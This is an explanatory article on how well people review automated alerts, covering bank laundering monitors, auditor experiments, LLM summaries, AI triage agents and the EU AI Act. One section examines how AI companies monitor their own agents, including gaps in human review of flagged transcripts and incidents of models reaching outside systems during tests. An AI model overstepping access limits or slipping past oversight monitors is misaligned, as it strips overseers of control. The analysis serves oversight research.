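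A bank that tracks only precision can record an improvement while its system detects less laundering. When Nahimana and Gaba combined several models into one, alerts on their simulated transactions fell from 72 to 65 and precision rose from 89% to 91%, but the number of laundering transactions flagged fell from 64 to 59. They conclude that combining models slightly reduced alerts without finding more laundering.

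An average time to close usually covers only closed alerts. If analysts close 90 easy alerts within a day and leave 10 hard ones open for a year, the average is at most a day. A single average also doesn't show which stage caused a delay. Pistillo and colleagues propose splitting it into the time from the act to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the remedy. OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent, so starting the review sooner would have saved three minutes at most.

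Douer and Meyer devised a more sophisticated measure of how far a person, as opposed to the system, determines the outcome. It uses *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

human share = *H*(decision, given the system's output) ÷ *H*(decision).

*H* stands for entropy. The share is 0 if the system's output fully determines what the person does, and 1 if the person's decisions are unrelated to the output. In the running example, it is about 45% across all 1,000,000 transactions, with reports as the decisions. Reviewers who accept everything would score 0, so the measure would reveal them. But analysts who reported 1,309 alerts chosen at random would also score 45%, and they would catch about 66 violations instead of 560. The share measures how much influence reviewers have, so a bank needs to know separately whether they use it well.

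Even the joint detection rate doesn't show which errors are the system's and which are the reviewers'. Bank A below is the running example, and Bank B has a weaker monitor and better analysts than Bank A.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 15,785 | 15,785 |
| Reports | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| Violations caught | 560 | 560 |
| Violations flagged | 800 | 590 |
| True alerts that analysts act on | 70% | 95% |
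| Planted violations that raise an alert, of 100 | 80 | 59 |
| Violations in 1,000 random dismissed alerts | about 17 | about 2 |

The first three rows are identical, so both banks would have the same override rate and recorded precision. But Bank A should work on its reviews, while doing so would waste Bank B's money.

The last two rows show how the banks differ. Planted violations test the monitor, and a second review of a random sample of dismissed alerts tests the analysts. Even if the second reviewers recognised only 70% of the violations in their sample, the gap between the banks would still be about 12 versus 1 or 2.

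A bank with a backlog also needs to know what share of alerts nobody has opened, and to check a sample of them to estimate how many true ones are waiting. It should recheck some of the alerts that analysts accepted, because otherwise it could improve all the other figures by reporting more innocent people. Planted cases only imitate misses, so sampling just below the alert threshold adds a check on real ones. Managers can manipulate these tests too, for instance by planting easy violations, so the people being evaluated should not design them.

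### Human review at AI companies

AI developers face this problem on a very large scale when they monitor their own AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. Other AI models read the agents' transcripts and flag possible misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that these monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

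For this ratio, they take the rate of flags, one or two per thousand transcripts, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the 50 reviews from its *Risk Report* (2026). From these figures they calculate that the company produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, a total that Anthropic does not publish, and that people review at most about 0.0001% of them.

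The two documents may not describe exactly the same monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues note that the figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The *Risk Report* dates from August, and at the end of that month Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. If the number of flags reflects the wider coverage and the number of reviews doesn't, the ratio combines figures from two periods. "Roughly 100,000" and "about 50" are also round numbers, so one in 2,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

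No outsider seems to have counted either figure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws only on Anthropic's own report, so it can't confirm the report's numbers. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor such measurements.

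The ratio shows that people look directly at very few of the flags, and that almost everything depends on the software that chooses the 50. It doesn't show that Anthropic ignores 99,950 real problems a week, because automated filtering and AI-written summaries narrow down the flags before a person sees any, and most flags may well be false.

The ratio also doesn't measure *r*, the share of true alerts reviewed. Suppose 40 of the 100,000 flags are serious. If the filter ranks all 40 in its top 50, people review all 40. If it chooses 50 flags at random, they review about one serious case a year. The company would report 50 reviews out of 100,000 flags either way.

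To find out which is closer to the truth, Anthropic could have people review a random sample of the flags that the filter discards. The sample would need to be large, because even if reviewers found nothing in 300 discarded flags, there could still be about 1,000 serious cases a week. Planted cases would be more informative. Apollo Research has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review.

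Fifty reviews a week may usually be enough, but far too few in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At the usual pace, people would need 100 weeks to review them, and the agents would keep working in the meantime. The company would presumably assign more reviewers, though it is unclear how many people it could find who understand the transcripts.

OpenAI's figures look similar. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 produced moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review. Many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity level.

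OpenAI also compared the alerts with what its employees had noticed for themselves, and the monitor had flagged every case they reported. This is a useful check on *d*, and few banks publish anything like it. The result is more reassuring if there were many cases. If employees reported ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such behaviour would still have about a 5% chance of flagging them all. Employees are also likely to notice the most blatant cases, which a monitor should find easiest.

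A review ratio is no help with transcripts that no one scanned. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later explained that the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. The wider search found all four incidents.

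## Arranging review so that people respond well

In the running example, analysts wrongly dismiss 240 of the 800 true alerts and accept 749 false ones. The bank could hire better analysts, but it can also change what they know about the monitor, what their managers reward, what they see on screen and who checks their decisions. Most of these changes reduce one kind of mistake at the risk of increasing the other, because whatever makes analysts more willing to act on true alerts usually makes them more willing to act on false ones too.

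### What reviewers know about the tool

Bank analysts seldom build the monitor whose alerts they review, but auditors sometimes build their own tests, so researchers can compare people who made a tool with people who inherited it. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, gave 173 senior auditors in the Netherlands a hypothetical case about a division's sales. Most saw the same five charts. Four fitted the reported growth, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as staff numbers and floor space. That mismatch is a warning sign of fraud, because a business rarely sells more with fewer staff and less space.

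Some of the auditors first worked through the steps of developing the charts. Others learned that a colleague had made them, and a third group also received a memo explaining how. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* gives the results of the version published in 2025. Of the auditors who had worked through the steps, 54% pursued the red flag, compared with 26% of those who knew only that a colleague had made the charts and 34% of those who also received the memo.

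Li and colleagues attribute the gap to *psychological ownership*, the feeling that the test is one's own, which makes auditors feel responsible for its findings. They acknowledge that the opposite result was possible, because auditors who don't have to build a test have more energy left to follow up on what it finds.

The evidence for the memo is weaker than the evidence for ownership. The experiment had five groups. One saw no charts, and another read the memo and imagined having made the charts. The researchers merged this second group with the memo group. If the five groups were about equal in size, roughly 35 auditors inherited the test without a memo and 70 with one. A gap of eight percentage points between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

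The red flag was also worth pursuing in every case, so the experiment can't show whether ownership helps people tell good flags from bad ones or just makes them pursue more flags. In a bank where 95% of alerts are false, pursuing more flags would mostly add work.

A memo takes so little effort that a bank might reasonably try one anyway. It would help most if it listed the transactions that never reach the monitor, because analysts who know about a gap are less likely to assume that no alerts there means no problem. At TD Bank, internal assessments wrongly listed domestic ACH transfers as covered. Including each rule's precision, the share of its alerts that are genuine, is riskier. It would help analysts use their time well, but those who respond to alerts only about as often as the alerts are genuine would dismiss more of the true alerts from a rule with low precision. The memo in the experiment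 described the work that had gone into the test, and a bank that copied this might only persuade its analysts to trust a poor monitor.

### Rewards for checks that find nothing

An analyst who carefully reviews 20 alerts at 5% precision has a 36% chance of finding no violations. If managers praise only the discovery of violations, many careful analysts will get no praise and may conclude that careful checks are a waste of time.

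Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Rech Schaefer study what they call *costly skepticism*, a reasonable check that takes time or annoys the client and finds nothing wrong. They tested the obvious remedy, rewarding such checks, in three experiments. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* summarises all three, and an earlier draft of their paper, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, describes the first in detail.

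In that experiment, 112 practising auditors read that they were new to a client and had already made one such check. Half learned that their supervisor had given them a good evaluation for it, and the other half got a middling one. All of them then examined sales figures that conflicted with other evidence, such as a falling number of customers.

The rewarded auditors were less likely to act on the conflict between the client's figures and the fall in customers. They noticed it and recognised that a larger fall contradicted the figures more strongly, but they were no more likely to investigate when the fall was larger. They were also less willing to tell their manager about the most serious conflicts.

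The researchers explain this as a wish to protect the good evaluation, which another fruitless check could only put at risk. Auditors rarely get credit for a check that finds nothing, so the rewarded ones thought they had been lucky and didn't expect it to happen again. Their pessimism was realistic, since supervisors in earlier studies had marked auditors down for such checks even when they agreed that the check was appropriate or the auditor had asked permission first.

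The second experiment compared 36 auditors with 52 accounting graduate students. The auditors again responded badly to the reward, but the students became more likely to follow up red flags. Brazel concludes that auditors learn their caution at work, which is plausible, although the two groups differ in other ways too. In the third experiment, half of the 71 students learned that their supervisor consistently supported such checks, which raised their willingness to investigate more than a single reward had.

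Consistent support therefore looks more promising than an occasional bonus, but students have not yet learned to distrust it. Among the practising auditors in the first experiment, those who had often received such rewards in their careers were more motivated to investigate, yet a new reward still made them want to stop rather than risk what they had gained. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that consistent rewards made practising auditors more sceptical, except when most flags were likely to be false. A bank where only 5% of alerts are correct probably has to improve its alerts before rewards will have much effect.

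Rewarding reasonable checks that find nothing may have to start above the immediate supervisor. In a survey, 127 audit supervisors rated a subordinate's reasonable but fruitless check more highly if they expected their own superiors to reward them for it.

If rewards work, analysts will dismiss fewer true alerts, but they may also spend hours on harmless ones or escalate them needlessly. A bank that rewards analysts for the number of checks they make encourages this needless work. It would do better to have someone read a sample of files and judge whether each check made sense given what the analyst knew at the time.

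### Explanations and AI-written summaries

Compliance teams also have to decide what to show analysts with each alert. A score alone gives analysts nothing to check, and a chart of the factors behind the score takes time to read. Some banks now have a language model write a short summary instead.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. It looks for *money mules*, people whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. The nurse would be one if a thief were paying her. A classifier scores each customer using 280 facts about their transactions, account and contacts. A standard method called SHAP then calculates how much each fact raised or lowered the score, and a language model writes up the ten most influential facts for the analyst.

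The bank compared a month of live use with its old rules. The last two rows below are calculated from the first two.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed alerts | about 129 | about 269 |
| Alerts not confirmed | about 82 | about 33 |

Three analysts thus confirmed about twice as many mules while wasting less time on other customers. (Precision was high even under the old rules, so this queue was very different from the one in the running example.)

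Most of the gain presumably comes from the classifier, because it chooses which customers the analysts see, and the language model writes only about alerts the classifier has already raised. But the summaries may have inflated the 89%, because an alert counts as confirmed when an analyst agrees with it, and the analysts had just read a text about why the customer looked suspicious. Nobody reviewed the new alerts without summaries for comparison. The classifier also reached 91% precision in a test on cases from December 2025, but those labels came partly from analysts as well.

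The evidence for the summaries themselves is analysts' opinions of them. Analysts said the summaries took less effort to read than the charts in an earlier version and let them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation, which would make review faster. They also said the summaries drew their attention to warning signs outside the payment data that they didn't usually monitor, which could improve their judgement if those signs are informative. Zhang and colleagues don't report review times or error rates with and without the summaries.

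Evaluators rated three language models' summaries of 20 alerts on a scale of 1 to 5. The model chosen got 4.2 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the models were exaggerating how much a fact had influenced the alert's score, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test did not cover innocent customers, who have the most to lose from a persuasive summary. The bank's format requires red flags, reasons and supporting evidence, which leaves the model little room to offer an innocent explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of non-experts found such summaries convincing, but a convincing summary of a false alert makes a reviewer more likely to accept the alert.

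Torres and colleagues designed a system with a more balanced format. The language model must list the evidence for and against its recommendation separately, name what is missing and suggest a next step. For the nurse, the summary might list the $62,000 and the quick payment onwards as grounds for suspicion, a note about a flat sale as evidence against, and the sender's identity as missing. An analyst could use this to decide whether to escalate, and would find it harder to overlook the innocent explanation. However, Torres and colleagues measured the quality of the model's output and did not test whether it helped reviewers make better decisions.

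Language models can also draft the suspicious activity report. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025, *Co-Investigator AI*) asked models of the GPT-4 generation to write reports directly from case data. The drafts were sound for simple cases. In complicated cases, the models invented transactions and conversations even when instructed to add nothing, and checking the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. The paper gives no counts, and current models probably invent less.

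Time savings are hard to interpret on their own, because reviewers also finish sooner when they stop checking. Suppose summaries cut a review in the running example from 20 minutes to 12. The bank would save about 2,100 hours, but if analysts also began to accept 7% of false alerts instead of 5%, it would report about 300 more innocent customers. To find out whether summaries have this effect, the bank could withhold them from a random share of alerts, including some with known answers, and compare both review times and mistakes.

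### AI that works the alerts first

A bank can go further and let AI investigate each alert, so that people see only the ones it passes on. This greatly reduces people's work and the number of false alerts they see. But if the AI dismisses a true alert, no person sees it.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on alerts of the kind that security operations centres (SOCs) handle. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack. An AI agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding records, and had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best dismissed 40.4% of the attack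 alerts and the worst 70.2%.

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent looked for the wrong name or in the wrong hour. However, 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals across the five methods came after the agent had retrieved some records.

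Asking agents to review their own work led to more wrong decisions. With one method, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. With another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Most of the agents also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal ends the investigation and an escalation leads to another review.

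Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system of several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second receives the verdict and evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough. The system dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, about 230, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% under the earlier methods. About 12 of those 230 were false.

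The drop in missed attacks must have come from how the first agent investigated, including its instruction to treat an empty search as an open question, and not from the second agent's challenge. The final decision differed from the first agent's verdict in 31 cases, and in all of them the first agent had wanted to escalate a harmless alert. The later stages therefore prevented false escalations but caught no attacks that the first agent had missed. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system but made five false escalations instead of one.

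The main test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have beaten the new system without reading any evidence. In a second test, on 337 alerts from a different attack, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. That result is more reassuring, though 20 attack alerts is a small sample. Performance also depended heavily on the model. With the same design, one small open model did as well as GPT-4.1, while another caught only 9% of the attacks.

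The table shows the alerts that would reach people after AI triage at the bank in the running example, if these error rates carried over from network security to payments.

| | No AI triage | Best of the five methods | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts that reach analysts | 800 | 477 | 775 |
| Violations caught if analysts act on 70% | 560 | 334 | 543 |
| Violations caught by perfect analysts | 800 | 477 | 775 |

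With the best of the older methods, even perfect analysts would catch fewer violations than the 560 the bank catches now. With the new system, analysts would need to act on just over 72% of the true alerts to match that number. That seems achievable, because they would receive about 950 alerts instead of 15,785 and could spend more than five hours on each.

About 81% of those 950 alerts would be true, so analysts would have good reason to trust them and might check them less. Even if they accepted half of the 176 remaining false alerts, they would report 88 innocent customers instead of 749. The larger danger is that the bank cuts staff in proportion to the drop in alerts. The remaining analysts would then have no more time per alert than before, and the bank would catch fewer violations.

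### Checks on the reviewers

Besides measuring the joint detection rate, a bank can use planted cases to tell analysts quickly whether they were right, which is almost never possible with ordinary alerts.

The bank should plant innocent cases as well as violations. Otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by accepting every alert, and the test would encourage false accusations. The bank could use old alerts that a property deed or birth certificate later showed to be false, leaving the document out of the summary but available to anyone who looks for it.

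Planted cases are much less useful for ranking individuals. If an analyst catches 7 out of 10 planted violations, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60–79%, but few analysts could review that many planted cases without noticing the test. A manager who disciplines people based on ten cases will mostly punish them for bad luck, and may teach the others to escalate everything.

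A second check is to have another analyst review the same alert without seeing the first decision. A colleague who starts from the first analyst's notes is likely to repeat their mistakes. The security study also suggests that a separate reviewer matters, because agents that reread their own reasoning did more harm than good. Those were AI agents, though, and people may be better at correcting themselves.

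The effect of a second review on errors depends on which alerts get one and what happens when the reviewers disagree. The figures below assume that the second analyst is as accurate as the first, that their mistakes are independent, and that each of their reviews takes 20 minutes. They also assume that the specialist is as accurate as the one in the escalation example and takes the same three hours.

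| Arrangement | Violations reported | Innocent transactions reported | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst per alert | 560 | 749 | 0 |
| Second review of accepted alerts, report only if both accept | 392 | 37 | 436 |
| The same, but a specialist decides disagreements | 543 | 144 | 3,076 |
| Second review of dismissed alerts, report if either accepts | 728 | 1,461 | 4,825 |

Requiring two people to agree before a report almost eliminates false accusations but misses 168 more violations. Reviewing dismissed alerts finds 168 more violations but nearly doubles the number of innocent transactions reported. Sending disagreements to a specialist seems the best compromise here, but it takes far more work. In practice, all these differences would be smaller, because two analysts with the same training and the same file tend to be wrong about the same cases. A bank that can't afford any of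 these options could still review a random sample blind to find out which kind of alert its analysts disagree about.

Written reasons make both checks more useful if they are specific. A second reader can check "Sold a flat, contract in file, amount matches" against the file, but has nothing to test in a stock sentence such as "activity consistent with customer profile". At UBS, the reason for closing the alerts on the professor in Russia contradicted his file, and anyone who compared the two would have seen this.

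The bank should ask for a reason whichever way the analyst decides. Otherwise, analysts in a hurry will favour the decision that doesn't need one. Summaries by language models complicate this, because an analyst can paste the model's text without adding their own judgement. Having analysts write a line of their own reasoning before they see the model's recommendation would probably help, at least for the sample that gets a blind second review, although it would take up some of the time the summary was supposed to save.

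### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rule on human oversight. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to stop the system.

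The article addresses reviewers who accept false alerts far more than those who dismiss true ones. It names only excessive reliance as a bias, and a reviewer who has the power to override alerts can also use it wrongly. It also requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, which is easier to achieve than getting them to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, so it will be difficult to test whether a system meets the requirement.

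When a system identifies people from a distance by features such as their faces, the article also bars the organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. European or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

Most anti-money-laundering monitors fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, place these monitors outside that class unless the bank's system is also meant to assess creditworthiness. The credit-scoring category also excludes tools whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. If a bank's system falls within a use the Act lists as high-risk, adding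 a human reviewer doesn't exempt it, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems is likely to cover some other compliance systems. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the list includes tools that monitor employees' performance, but not systems that an employer uses only to meet a legal duty and not to assess staff. A program that scans traders' messages because the law requires it could therefore become high-risk if managers started using its alerts in annual reviews. The list also includes systems that evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits. It may therefore cover a system like the Dutch childcare model, depending on whether the system helps decide eligibility or only looks for fraud.

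None of these duties apply yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that makers can follow to show that they comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
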